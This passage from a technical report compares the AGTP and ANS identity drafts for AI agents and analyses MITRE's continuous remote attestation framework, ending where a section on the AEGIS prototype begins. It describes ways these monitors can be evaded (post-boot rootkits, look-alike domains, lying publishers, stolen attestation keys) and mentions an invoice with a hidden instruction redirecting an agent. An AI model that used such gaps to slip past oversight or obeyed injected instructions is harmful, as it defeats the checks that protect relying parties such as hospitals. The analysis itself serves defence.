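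More organisations support ANS than AGTP. GoDaddy already runs a registry on the ANS design, and in June 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. GoDaddy keeps the architecture document in a public GitHub repository, ans-registry. The Linux Foundation project has eight repositories of its own, and *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS* (Rudra, 2026) describes their code as early. Hood writes that working implementations already follow parts of the AGTP rules, but names none. Neither draft reports a test of its tiers.

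### Tiers that the agent carries

In AGTP, a "governance platform" registers agents. When the platform activates an agent, it assigns the agent a trust tier and writes that tier into the agent's founding record, the Agent Genesis. The agent later presents an Agent Identity Document, which also states the tier.

| Tier | What the registrant must prove | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Verified | One of three verification paths, plus a certified package | Anything in AGTP's list of permissions, including payments and delegation |
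| 2, Org-Asserted | Nothing about its organisation, which it merely names | Query documents and knowledge |
| 3, Experimental | Nothing | Run in development and testing only |

A field called the verification path records how the platform checked the agent. It has four possible values.

- **dns-anchored:** the registrant answered an automated challenge that only someone in control of the claimed internet domain could answer.
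- **log-anchored:** the platform entered the Genesis in a transparency log, a record to which its operator can add but which nobody can alter unnoticed.
- **hybrid:** the registrant proved control of a domain and also signed with the key to a blockchain address.
- **org-asserted:** nobody checked anything. This is the value for Tier 2.

For Tier 1, the registrant must also submit the agent as a .nomo package with a valid certificate chain, and the platform checks the package's hash.

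The three Tier 1 paths prove different things, although Hood declares them equally strong. For example, a domain check ties the agent to whoever controls the accounting firm's website. A log entry shows that a platform published this Genesis and has not changed it since, and the registrant needs no domain. The certificates in the package may name somebody, but Hood does not specify whom they must name. A hospital that wants to know whether an agent belongs to its accounting firm therefore has to check the verification path as well as the tier.

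The limits on Tier 2 are unsettled. One passage lets a Tier 2 agent go beyond queries if it holds an AGTP agent certificate, which binds its identity to the encrypted connection. Another passage restricts the agent until it moves up to Tier 1, with or without the certificate. Hood has not yet written the procedure for moving up.

The tier that a server reports for an agent can also come from the operator rather than the Genesis. If the Identity Document declares a tier, the server hosting the agent must not replace it with the one in the Genesis. If no tier is declared, the server uses the Genesis, and if there is no Genesis, it assumes Tier 2. Hood wants to preserve the operator's intent, but under this rule an operator who declares Tier 1 will get Tier 1 in the server's replies even if the Genesis records Tier 2. The server can put the tier in a header, a line of data attached to each reply,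 and Hood allows relying parties to act on that header alone. Hood forbids this for trust scores because no issuer's signature covers a header, an objection that applies equally to tiers.

A gateway can protect itself by ignoring the header and checking the Genesis against a list of platforms whose keys it trusts. It treats any other Genesis as lower-tier. Hood requires the verification path to be checked before an agent can join an "overlay", a group restricted to Tier 1 agents. A hospital would be wise to require this check everywhere.

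The trust score is separate from the tier. It runs from 0.0 to 1.0 and summarises the agent's conduct. The issuer, the authority that registered the agent, calculates and signs it. Hood names five inputs: the agent's provenance, attestation evidence, past behaviour, reputation with other agents and compliance with policy. Attestation evidence of the kind RFC 9334 describes therefore raises one input to the score, but no tier requires it.

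Issuers choose their own formula for the score. Hood's sample document lists a score of 0.78 and four inputs of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85, with a fifth left blank. The plain average of the four is 0.825, so this issuer weighted them somehow, but readers cannot find out how. A new agent should start between 0.40 and 0.60, so a zone with a minimum of 0.50 could admit agents with no record.

Every score needs a timestamp, and a gateway must treat a score without one as missing. The issuer's signature covers the score and the timestamp together, so nobody can attach a new time to an old score. Before using a score, the gateway must verify its signature, range and age, and confirm that it recognises the issuer.

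### Tiers that the client earns

To register an agent with ANS, the registrant submits a domain, a version number, at least one address for the agent and a certificate request. A Registration Authority checks that the registrant controls the domain, issues two certificates and seals the registration in a transparency log. The server certificate covers the domain and comes from a public certificate authority, as an ordinary website's does. The identity certificate covers the domain and the software version, and comes from a private authority.

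Anyone who connects to the agent can then make up to three checks.

| Tier | Checks | What success adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate is valid | The server belongs to that domain |
| Silver | Bronze, and the certificate's fingerprint matches the one in the domain's signed DNS records | The domain's owner published this certificate |
| Gold | Silver, and the registration is in the transparency log | The Registration Authority sealed this registration, and nobody has altered it |

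DNS is the internet's directory of names, and the signatures on its records give the client a second source besides the certificate authorities. Two clients that check the same agent on the same day can correctly reach different tiers. A hospital rule that says "Gold only" therefore requires the hospital's own gateway to check the agent each time, whereas "Tier 1 only" relies on checks that a platform made at registration. The ANS meaning is harder to abuse, since an agent cannot arrive with a Gold rating. GoDaddy does not use this meaning consistently. Its *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* presents Bronze, Silver and Gold as badges of how strongly someone has validated an agent's identity.

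Courtney and colleagues define the tiers for a client that connects to an agent, and the tiers concern the agent's server certificate. At a gateway, the agent is the one connecting and it presents its identity certificate, so a zone owner also has to adapt the checks to verify the caller. The draft includes a DNS record for the identity certificate's fingerprint as well, so the hospital could build equivalent checks for callers, but it would have to write the rules itself.

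Under the draft, a client that cannot reach the log continues with the Silver checks and records the downgrade. This fallback suits a zone that recommends Gold, but a zone that requires Gold must override it. Otherwise, an attacker who can block traffic to the log can force a downgrade to Silver.

ANS relies on separate services called Trust Index providers to assess an agent's quality, which its tier does not measure. Under the *Trust Index Spec*, a provider gives each agent five scores from 0 to 100, for integrity, identity, solvency, behaviour and safety. In the examples Courtney and colleagues give, a certificate that vouches for an organisation or a link to a registered legal entity raises the identity score. A published description of the agent that matches the hash in the log raises the integrity score. Transaction records, settlement rates and disputes are evidence of behaviour.

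Five scores are more useful to a zone than one. The hospital's records cluster could require a high safety score and ignore solvency, while a supplier that gives credit might require high solvency and ignore safety. The *Trust Index Spec* also grades the vetting of the agent's operator as Basic, Verified or Premium. Unlike Gold, that grade describes the operator, so a gateway can complete a Gold check on an agent whose operator is only Basic.

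### One agent, new software

Suppose the accounting firm registered its invoice agent in both systems last year, and nobody has complained about it since. Yesterday the firm moved the agent to a different language model. This morning the agent requests access to the billing network.

| The hospital wants to know | AGTP | ANS |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | Whoever controlled the firm's domain at activation | Whoever controlled the firm's domain yesterday, when the new version was due for a fresh check |
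| How has it behaved? | One signed score, by the issuer's formula | Five signed scores, by the provider's formula |
| Has the software changed? | No answer, unless the issuer's formula reacts to the change | Yes: new version, new certificate, yesterday's date in the log |
| And if the firm kept quiet about the change? | No answer | No sign of it |

In AGTP, the agent is still Tier 1 because Hood's draft has no step that lowers the tier or resets the score when the software changes after activation. As in KTP, the score still reflects the old model, even if its timestamp is recent.

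The hospital could use ANS to set rules by version, for example by letting any version less than a week old read invoices but not change them. But the behaviour score may not reflect a change of version, because Courtney and colleagues expect providers to accumulate reputation by domain, and the domain stays the same across versions. The old version also stays active until the firm retires it, so the hospital may see both.

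All this depends on the firm registering the change. Courtney and colleagues claim only that the log proves which version an operator declared and when. They open with a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model, but their design does not solve that problem, because they leave evidence from a TEE about the running code to future work. The Linux Foundation went further in its announcement, claiming that ANS can show whether an agent's code is unchanged. Under the current draft, ANS can show only whether the operator has announced a change. Even an honest operator may not know of a change if the model runs on another company's servers.

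### High scores without proof

Hood accepts that a Tier 2 agent, whose organisation nobody has checked, may have a score of 0.85, while a Tier 1 agent may have 0.30. A gateway with a minimum score of 0.80 and no rule about tiers would admit the Tier 2 agent and refuse the Tier 1 agent. Hood responds that relying parties must never treat tier and score as one field, and that the Tier 2 agent is only allowed to make queries in any case.

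That answer is reasonable for a price list but weaker for patient records, which a thief can steal just by running a query. A good record also helps only if the agent at the gateway is the one that earned it, and a Tier 2 agent without a certificate has not shown that. As a partial fix, Hood recommends letting a low value for provenance or attestation drag down the whole score. An issuer that followed this advice would seldom give an unverified agent a score of 0.85, but the advice is not binding.

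Every agent registered in ANS has proved control of a domain, so every score is backed by some cryptographic proof. But control of a domain doesn't prove that an agent belongs to the business it claims to represent. Courtney and colleagues describe a payment agent that is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier and cannot tell the supplier's domain from a look-alike that an attacker has registered. The attacker could register the look-alike with ANS too. The certificate would be valid, the DNS record would match and the log would contain the registration, so the payment agent's verification would reach Gold.

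Evidence about the organisation, such as a legal entity identifier (a standard code for companies), could expose the attacker, but the draft makes this evidence optional. The hospital can also record its accounting firm's real domain in advance, though this works only for partners it already knows.

### Old scores and revoked agents

Hood recommends a maximum age for a score according to what the agent wants to do with it.

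| Operation | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Read-only query | 24 hours |
| Execution with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Writing data and other outside effects | 5 minutes |
| Delegating elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchases and other financial transactions | 30 seconds |

Zone owners may choose other limits but must document them. The hospital should choose a shorter limit for patient records, because the table sets limits by type of operation and ignores the sensitivity of the data. If an issuer drops an agent's score to 0.00 at noon, a gateway that accepts day-old scores could rely on the earlier document and let the agent read patient records until the next morning.

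At the other end of the table, the limits clash with Hood's advice to issuers. For agents that make purchases, issuers should refresh scores at least every 5 minutes. An issuer that takes the full 5 minutes leaves its agents with a score fresh enough for a purchase during only

30 ÷ 300 = 10% of the time.

In ANS, evidence is updated at different rates. Courtney and colleagues write that behavioural signals can update in seconds, while an audit is renewed once a year. A new score can therefore rest on an audit that predates the agent's current version. Their sample agent's version 1.5.0 was registered on 5 March 2026, but the security audit listed for it is dated 15 January, seven weeks earlier, and remains valid until January 2027. The auditors may never have seen version 1.5.0. A zone owner should ask for the dates of the evidence as well as the date of the score.

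AGTP leaves revocation mostly unspecified. Hood lists as open work how to downgrade a tier and what should happen to a Tier 1 agent whose operator loses its domain. For dns-anchored agents, a gateway can look up the required DNS record itself and refuse the agent if the record is gone. Log-anchored agents have no equivalent record, so the gateway depends on the issuer to lower the score.

ANS has a fuller revocation procedure. The Registration Authority revokes a registration when the owner retires the agent or when control of the domain changes, and seals the revocation in the log. The private certificate authority should then report the certificate as revoked within 5 minutes, but this is a design target and the draft has no measurements. GoDaddy also advertises an emergency route that lets an owner revoke immediately.

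An agent can also carry a receipt from the log, which lets a gateway confirm the registration without taking the time to contact the log. The receipt proves only that the registration took place, and it still verifies after the certificate is revoked, so a gateway that accepts receipts must separately check that the certificate is still valid.

Outside monitors watch for mismatches between an agent's live records and the log. If enough of them report the same fault and the Registration Authority confirms it, the authority suppresses the agent, and directories that follow the log remove it. An agent that already knows the hospital's address does not need a directory, so suppression keeps it out only if the gateway also checks the log. The draft does not list bad conduct alone as grounds for revocation. An agent caught stealing from one hospital would keep a valid identity, and the next hospital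 would have to rely on the agent's scores.

### Who pays the registry

Both designs borrow their model from credit bureaus, whose main customers are the lenders who use their scores. Neither draft specifies whether agents' operators or zone owners would pay the registry. If operators pay, the registry has a financial incentive to rate their agents favorably.

An AGTP issuer both registers an agent and scores it, and Hood sets no rule on payment, so the same company could collect the registration fee and decide the score. Hood recommends that issuers publish their methods, give no weight to what agents claim about themselves and base scores on observable evidence, and suggests that gateways compare several issuers. But Hood also calls the scoring formula a provider's intellectual property and competitive advantage, which gives providers a reason to publish as little as possible. Tier 1 requires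 the .nomo package, whose name resembles that of Hood's employer, Nomotic. If Nomotic controls the format, it would have a stake in every Tier 1 registration.

Courtney and colleagues separate identity checks, which the Registration Authority carries out, from scoring, which competing Trust Index providers do using the same log. They leave fees and disputes to a later paper on governance. The separation is also weaker in practice, because GoDaddy sells domains, runs the registry and has its own public certificate authority sign the server certificates. A more thoroughly vetted certificate raises an agent's identity score, so a company in GoDaddy's position earns more when operators seek higher scores. The better certificate reflects a real check of the organisation, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be if the company sold the score itself.

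The same company may also run both the Registration Authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues admit that their safeguards fail if the two collude. Their main remedy is to publish the log's fingerprint on an independent ledger, which would expose later tampering but not a registration that was false from the start.

MolTrust, a competing vendor, attacks the credit-bureau model itself in its blog post *June 2026. Big names. Big announcement. All that AI. Same trust model* (2026). Under the *Trust Index Spec*, a zone checks the provider's signature without recalculating the score, and two providers may score the same agent differently. MolTrust objects that a borrower can dispute a bad credit score with a bureau and a regulator, while an agent that trades in milliseconds has nobody to appeal to. It also suggests that clients may pick the cheapest provider.

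MolTrust's alternative is a solvency score that anyone can recalculate, because the formula is published and the inputs come from a public blockchain. MolTrust concedes that most agents currently score zero, because their balances come from credit grants rather than deposits on the chain. Outsiders could recalculate a score for the accounting agent's behaviour inside the hospital's billing network only if the hospital published its logs.

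## Repeated attestation in confidential computing: the MITRE framework

Courtney and colleagues leave evidence about an agent's running code out of ANS for now, and none of the AGTP tiers requires it. Confidential computing, which runs programs inside TEEs, can supply this evidence. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it. But according to Spina and colleagues, most attestation in this field happens only once, when the workload boots.

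MITRE's framework would repeat attestation every 60 seconds by default. It is still a public review draft, version 0.9.6, dated May 2026. MITRE wrote it with Fr0ntierX, which develops a confidential computing platform, and Invary, which sells software that checks a running operating system for tampering. MITRE (2026) released the draft and three annexes on 16 July, and MITRE's project page, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, set 31 August as the deadline for comments. The framework has no test results yet. An open-source implementation is still to come, and MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) lists testing the defences against such an implementation as future work.

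### The gap after boot

Suppose the accounting firm's machine boots at nine, passes its check and gets access to the hospital's patient records. At ten past nine, an attacker installs a rootkit, software that hides inside the operating system's kernel. The evidence from nine o'clock doesn't change, and if the rule requires evidence only at boot, nobody asks for more until the machine restarts. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a similar limit for virtual machines, which keep loading kernels, drivers and programs while they run.

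Some systems already repeat attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network whose machines attest again roughly every 72 minutes. Each machine puts its graphics processor's report inside the main processor's signed report, so a verifier receives both as one proof.

Spina and colleagues add a layer of evidence that the machine collects again in every round, because requesting attestation more often is not enough if the machine keeps signing the measurement it made at boot.

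### Three layers of evidence

| Layer | Question | Main evidence | When collected | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with sound firmware? | Report signed by the chip, start-up hashes, firmware version, proof that debugging is off | Mainly at boot | PASS, FAIL |
| 2, Image | Is the loaded software what its owner intended? | Hashes and signatures of containers, a log of programs loaded at boot, a signed list of software components | At boot and at events such as a container starting | PASS, FAIL |
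| 3, Runtime | Is the workload still behaving as expected? | State of the kernel, new programs, network connections, patterns of system calls | Every 60 seconds by default | PASS, ALERT, FAIL |

Layer 3 has a kernel part and an application part. For the kernel, the machine hashes the table that routes programs' requests and compares the hash with the value from boot. It also checks the loaded kernel modules against a list of permitted ones. Detecting subtler changes in kernel memory requires a specialised service. MITRE's threat model names Invary's product as an example, and Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* advertises that product as an implementation of Layer 3. One of the co-authors therefore has a commercial interest in the most demanding layer, although the draft endorses no products.

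The application part monitors which programs start, which addresses they contact and how they use the kernel. If the accounting agent opened a command shell or connected to an unknown server, Layer 3 should report it.

Spina and colleagues acknowledge that this layer misses some attacks. An attacker with enough privilege can redirect kernel functions without changing any of the hashed tables, so implementers must either check for such redirections or disclose that they don't. The layer also misses attackers who stay within the workload's normal pattern or hide stolen data in permitted connections. Code that a Python program fetches or generates while running may not appear in the log of loaded programs, which is a serious gap for AI agents because many are written in Python and some write code as part of their task.

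### The split verifier

Usually, the machine sends its evidence to a remote verifier. Spina and colleagues move verification into the machine. A gatherer collects the evidence, and an appraiser, inside the TEE or in a protected area next to it, compares the evidence with the reference values. A publisher then sends the signed result to the enterprise validator, which acts on it for the relying party.

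This "split verifier" keeps the accounting firm's process lists and memory contents private. It also saves bandwidth, since a kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory, which would be impractical to transmit every minute. The TEE also makes it harder for outsiders to interfere with the appraisal.

The disadvantage for the hospital is that it has to trust an appraiser running on the same machine that is being checked. How much trust this requires depends on where the appraiser runs. It may run at a higher privilege level than the workload's operating system, where a rootkit in that system cannot easily reach it. But the draft also allows the appraiser to run in a container beside the workload, and containers share a kernel, so a rootkit could feed it false readings.

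A badly configured appraiser could also issue false PASS verdicts with valid signatures. Spina and colleagues recommend including a hash of the appraiser's settings in the Layer 2 evidence, but the appraiser judges Layer 2, so it would be checking its own settings. The hospital would do better to request the hash and compare it with an approved value itself.

The draft distinguishes four consumers of attestation: the cloud provider, the tenant who rents machines, the application's operator and the end user. In the hospital example, the accounting firm is the operator and can see all the evidence about its own software. The hospital is much like an end user, who can verify the hardware proof but sees at most a summary of the other layers.

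### The decision matrix

The appraiser combines the layers' verdicts by fixed rules. Owners can change what counts as a failure within a layer, but not these rules.

| Platform | GPU | Image | Kernel | Application | Overall | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | PASS or N/A | PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS | Keep access |
| PASS | PASS or N/A | PASS | PASS | ALERT | ALERT | Keep access and send an alert |
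| FAIL | Any | Any | Any | Any | FAIL | Revoke at once |
| Any | FAIL | Any | Any | Any | FAIL | Revoke at once |
| Any | Any | FAIL | Any | Any | FAIL | Revoke at once |
| PASS | PASS or N/A | PASS | FAIL | Any | FAIL | Revoke |
| PASS | PASS or N/A | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | Revoke |

For combinations that the table omits, an ALERT without a FAIL gives an overall ALERT. Neither the table nor this rule covers a kernel ALERT with an application FAIL. Spina and colleagues surely mean that to be a FAIL, but code that followed the rules exactly would have no defined result for it.

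ALERT lets operators run Layer 3 in a "learn mode", which logs unusual behaviour without revoking access. Operators need this period to establish what normal behaviour looks like, but the draft sets no limit on its length. If Layer 3 stayed in learn mode permanently, an agent could send patient records to a stranger and keep its access, because the system would only raise an alert. Zone owners should therefore ask whether Layer 3 is still in learn mode.

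The matrix also has no intermediate level of access. RFC 9334 mentions reduced privileges as one possible response to a system that cannot prove it is in a good state. If a hospital wanted an ALERT to limit the accounting agent to reading invoices, it would have to add that rule to its own policy.

### Depth profiles

The draft grades attestation by depth, with three profiles.

| Profile | Active layers | What it proves | Suggested use |
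|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 | The workload runs in a genuine TEE | Minimum for confidential computing |
| Workload | 1 and 2 | Which software is in the TEE | Deployments that must meet compliance rules |
| Full | 1, 2 and 3 | The software still behaves as expected | Zero trust, continuous government authorisation, high-security AI |

The Hardware profile needs no appraiser or publisher, while the other two profiles need both. Only the Full profile really addresses the complaint about boot-time checks, because Layers 1 and 2 mainly describe the machine at boot or at a deployment event. Spina and colleagues mark Full as "Required" for its suggested uses, but the profiles are in a chapter of non-binding guidance, so "Required" here amounts to a recommendation.

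An inactive layer counts as N/A and does not affect the overall verdict. A machine on the Hardware profile can therefore earn a PASS without any check of its software, so its PASS means much less than one earned on the Full profile. Operators must disclose the active layers in the metadata that accompanies each verdict, and a gateway has to read that metadata before it relies on a PASS.

The profiles grade the amount of evidence, and whether a zone requires any is a separate decision. The hospital might require the Full profile for patient records and recommend the Workload profile for billing. At the supplier portal, where attestation is optional, it could give the higher query limit to any agent that meets the Hardware profile.

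### The attestation interval

The interval between checks must be configurable, and operators must disclose it. The draft recommends multiples of this interval for the "dead man's switch" (the length of silence after which a machine loses trust) and for the maximum life of a workload credential. The table applies those multiples to the draft's default interval and to the decentralised network's 72-minute interval, though the network does not claim to follow the draft.

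| Setting | Recommended length | With a 60-second interval | With a 72-minute interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence before trust ends | 2 intervals | 2 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Maximum life of a credential | 2 to 3 intervals | 2 to 3 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes to 3 hours 36 minutes |

Spina and colleagues set no upper limit on the interval. A machine that collected Layer 3 evidence once a day could still claim the Full profile, so a zone that requires Full should also set a maximum interval.

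The draft also recommends on-demand attestation, in which a validator triggers a check without waiting for the timer. The hospital could use it before an agent takes an action that could be costly, such as changing a supplier's bank details. This check collects the same evidence and applies the same rules as a scheduled one.

An appraiser may also sign compliance assertions, which state that a machine currently meets a particular technical control in a security standard. Their lifetime should match the interval, and a FAIL from any layer cancels them immediately. MITRE's *Annex A Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026) explains how to match evidence to such controls but states that a match is not certification.

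Frequent checks can do harm in factories and power stations, where software must respond within fixed times. The draft advises against checking more than once per control cycle there, because this would add no security and might disrupt the process.

### Provider trust stances

A relying party also has to decide whose word it accepts about the hardware. The draft calls this choice its provider trust stance.

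| Stance | Accepted evidence | Typical users |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-Inclusive | The chip's own certificate chain, a cloud provider's checking service, or a chip maker's checking service | Cloud providers and most of their tenants |
| Provider-Limited | The chip's own chain and selected services | Companies that run applications for others |
| Provider-Independent | The chip's own chain only | End users and highly regulated workloads |

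Any stance can be paired with any depth profile, so the hospital could demand "Full Depth, Provider-Independent" for its records cluster and "Workload Depth, Provider-Inclusive" for billing. The stricter demand takes more work to meet because, according to MITRE's *Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), neither cloud providers nor chip makers currently offer services for Layer 3 evidence. The accounting firm would therefore have to install its own components.

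Spina and colleagues contradict themselves about what a stance changes. In one passage, each machine has a single, authoritative verdict and consumers differ only in how much of the evidence they see. In another, the same evidence can produce different verdicts for consumers with different stances. The second reading makes more sense, because a stance would otherwise have no effect. Under that reading, a gateway cannot reuse another organisation's PASS without knowing which stance produced it.

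### Graphics processors

AI workloads often run on machines with several GPUs, each with its own attestation. The draft calls for evidence of each GPU's model, firmware and driver version, and proof that its memory encryption is on. This part is also non-binding, because GPU attestation is still changing and differs between makers.

On a machine with eight GPUs, each GPU must produce its own report, and if one report fails, the whole machine fails. Checking once a minute produces 11,520 GPU reports a day. If harmless faults caused one report in 100,000 to fail (a hypothetical rate), the machine would lose its access about once every nine days, and a cluster of 100 such machines would have 11 or 12 false failures a day. Spina and colleagues leave operators to work out whether frequent checks are practical at this scale.

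According to MITRE's annex on provider services, managed cloud services do not yet offer GPU evidence directly from the chip. The evidence goes through the maker's checking service, which is not accepted under the Provider-Independent stance, so the GPU verdict becomes N/A. The matrix still allows a PASS when a verdict is N/A. A hospital using this stance, the strictest, could therefore admit a machine without any accepted check of the processor that holds the model, while a more lenient hospital would have the maker's report.

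An owner can mark GPU attestation as required, but the draft specifies only what happens when a required check fails, not what happens when it returns N/A. Refusing the machine in that case would be safer, but for now it would exclude GPU workloads on managed cloud services from any zone with a Provider-Independent stance.

### Model weights and other AI controls

A file of model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing it at boot would delay startup too much. Spina and colleagues use authenticated encryption instead. The operator encrypts the weights and stores them with a value that makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the file. The machine has to decrypt the weights anyway, so it checks their integrity in the same step and records the resulting digest as evidence.

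Successful decryption shows that someone with the right key produced the file, but not which model the file contains. The accounting firm could encrypt different weights with the same key, and they would decrypt without an error. A separate control therefore checks the model publisher's signature over a list that includes the weights and configuration.

The machine also hashes the files that contain the system prompt, content filters and safety rules. Operators register the databases and documents that the model is allowed to access, and Layer 3 monitors for connections to anything else. The draft includes a placeholder for tools that detect drift in a model's answers, but does not yet define the evidence they should supply.

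None of this would stop an invoice with a hidden instruction from redirecting the accounting agent. Spina and colleagues place such attacks outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. Layer 3 might detect the redirected agent contacting a forbidden address. It would probably not detect the agent paying the wrong supplier through the usual billing interface, because that requires evidence about the agent's actions.

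### What happens after a FAIL

To let the relying party act on a verdict, the draft recommends making a workload's encryption keys depend on attestation. A key management service releases the keys only after a PASS and revokes them if any layer later fails, at which point the workload "effectively becomes inert". That phrase overstates the effect of revocation on material the machine has already decrypted. An agent that has opened 500 patient records still has them in memory, and a model that has finished loading may not need its key again until it restarts.

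Blocking traffic does more to contain an agent that is already inside. When the validator receives a FAIL, it can have the gateway drop the agent's connections. Filters inside the TEE can also block addresses not on a permitted list, but they run in the kernel that a rootkit would control, so the hospital shouldn't rely on them alone.

The third method uses workload credentials, which SPIRE can issue and renew only for machines with a PASS. After an ALERT, local policy decides whether the credential stays valid. After a FAIL, the machine should receive no new credential, and the owner may revoke the existing one or let it expire.

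Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine rather than repairing it in place. The replacement must pass a full check and inherits none of the old machine's access.

### The exposure window

If the owner only stops renewing credentials, a compromised agent can keep using the one it has. Suppose the interval is the draft's default of 60 seconds, the appraisal takes 5 seconds and each credential lasts 300 seconds. The last two figures are invented, so the results are illustrative.

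In the worst case, the attacker takes over just after a measurement. The next measurement comes 60 seconds later and the verdict 5 seconds after that. If the agent renewed its credential just before the verdict, it can use it for another 300 seconds:

60 + 5 + 300 = 365 seconds.

On average, the takeover falls halfway between two measurements, and the verdict arrives halfway through the credential's life:

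60 ÷ 2 + 5 + 300 ÷ 2 = 185 seconds.

| Response to a FAIL | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop renewing a 300-second credential | 365 seconds | 185 seconds |
| Stop renewing a 180-second credential | 245 seconds | 125 seconds |
| Stop renewing a 120-second credential | 185 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Revoke the credential or block traffic at once | 65 seconds | 35 seconds |

The 300-second credential lasts five intervals, more than the draft's recommended maximum of two to three. An agent copying ten patient records a second could take 3,650 in the worst case, compared with 650 if the hospital blocked it as soon as the verdict arrived.

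With these figures, shortening the credential's life reduces exposure more than checking more often. Halving the interval between checks reduces the average exposure from 185 to 170 seconds, while halving the credential's life reduces it to 110.

All these figures assume that the first check after the takeover detects it. If no layer detects the attack, the agent can keep renewing its credential indefinitely. The averages also assume that agents renew credentials only at expiry. If agents renewed halfway through each credential's life, the average exposure with a 300-second credential would rise to 260 seconds, but the maximum would not change.

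An attacker may also gain time by silencing the machine. The hospital must then wait for the dead man's switch, which takes 120 seconds at the default interval. If the takeover happens just after a measurement, the last good verdict arrives 5 seconds later, the silence lasts 120 seconds, and a newly renewed credential lasts another 300. The total is 425 seconds, a minute more than if a check had caught the attacker.

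### Lying publishers and replayed evidence

The hospital learns about a failure only if the publisher reports it. A compromised publisher could hold back a FAIL, resend an old PASS or alter a verdict. Spina and colleagues call this the lying publisher problem and offer several defences.

The hospital's validator stops trusting the machine if a regular signed message doesn't arrive on time. The validator has to keep this timer itself because, in one part of the draft, the publisher is supposed to announce a FAIL when a machine stops sending messages, and a dishonest publisher would not do so.

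Every message carries a counter that only increases, and the validator prevents replay by rejecting any message whose counter is not higher than the last one it saw. A validator can also send a nonce with a direct query and check that the signed answer contains it. A restart resets the counter, so the validator must discard all trust from the previous session and require a full new check.

Forgery is harder to rule out. Spina and colleagues argue that the publisher cannot forge evidence because it lacks the TEE's signing keys. But the publisher signs the status, counter and time of each message with its own key, and an attacker who controls that key can give a false PASS a valid publisher signature. The validator therefore also has to check the appraiser's underlying signed result.

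The draft's remaining defence is a public transparency log of appraisal results, which would expose any difference between what the publisher told the hospital and what the log recorded. This works only if the appraiser writes to the log directly. The draft doesn't specify who writes to it, and a publisher that controlled the entries could log the same false result it gave the hospital. MITRE's threat model doesn't list the log among its defences against a lying publisher.

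Evidence can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. An attacker could show a hospital genuine evidence from one TEE while the hospital's traffic goes to another computer. To prevent this, the draft ties the evidence to the public key of the encrypted connection. This protection fails if a load balancer or gateway decrypts the traffic on the way, and Spina and colleagues acknowledge that this affects most real deployments.

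An owner can pass the traffic through without decrypting it, but the gateway then cannot inspect individual requests. Alternatively, the two endpoints can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first, or the intermediary can undergo attestation itself. The hospital would also have to adapt these rules, because they protect a client that connects to an attested server, and the accounting agent is itself the client. The draft leaves attestation between agents to future work.

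### Wrong reference values

A dishonest administrator at the accounting firm could approve a tampered kernel by adding its hash to the reference values. The draft therefore has the platform vendor supply the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, while the firm supplies those for its own applications. The firm cannot override the vendor's values, and the appraiser must be able to tell the two sets apart, for example by their signing keys.

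This protects the hospital from an insider at the firm, but not from a mistake or a compromise at the vendor. If the vendor approves a bad kernel, every machine with that kernel will pass. MITRE's threat model assumes that the keys for signing software releases are safe and generally treats the firm's policy for its own applications as correct.

An outdated value causes the opposite problem. It keeps a freshly patched agent out at the gateway and, when checks repeat, can eject one in the middle of a task, because Layer 2 has no ALERT and any mismatch means immediate revocation. If the value belongs to the vendor, neither the firm nor its administrator can correct it, so the vendor has to publish new values before anyone installs the patch.

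### Residual risks and physical access

Spina and colleagues list several risks that remain even if the framework works as intended. A cloud provider can shut down the machine or cut its connection, since a TEE protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability. Shared hardware may have undiscovered side channels, through which one program on a chip can infer another's secrets. The workload's own code may also have flaws. An attacker who changes a single value in memory that marks a user as an administrator runs no new code, so Layer 3 would not detect the attack.

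The threat model also excludes physical attacks and assumes that nobody has compromised the chips' attestation keys. In 2025, researchers with physical access extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers with current Intel and AMD chips (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD replied that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its product (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel took the same position (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). The researchers told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on these processors, and Nvidia acknowledged the issue (Cybersecurity Help, *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*).

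A chip maker may still address an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a different flaw that also requires physical access. AMD placed this flaw outside the threat model too, but began releasing firmware updates for it in December 2025.

Repeating the check does not protect against a stolen key, because whoever has the key can sign valid evidence for every check. A zone owner's main protection is then the physical security of the building that houses the server. MITRE's threat model makes the cloud provider responsible for this, even though it includes a malicious insider at that provider among the attackers. A relying party with a Provider-Independent stance therefore depends on the provider to keep people away from the hardware.

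If the accounting firm runs the agent on its own server, it has that physical access. Owners of machines in a decentralised network have it too. None of the three layers includes evidence of where a machine is or who can open its case, so the hospital would have to settle that by contract or inspection.

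## AI agents on supercomputers: attesting what an agent does

Behavioural attestation compares a signed record of an agent's actions with limits set beforehand, so it can expose an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a file, which hash checks cannot do. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to research clusters, the groups of powerful linked computers that many scientists share. The system, AEGIS, is a working prototype from Texas Tech University, with one co-author at Nvidia. The team tested it on a single machine and in simulation, and reports no use at a live computing centre.

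### Four zones, one account

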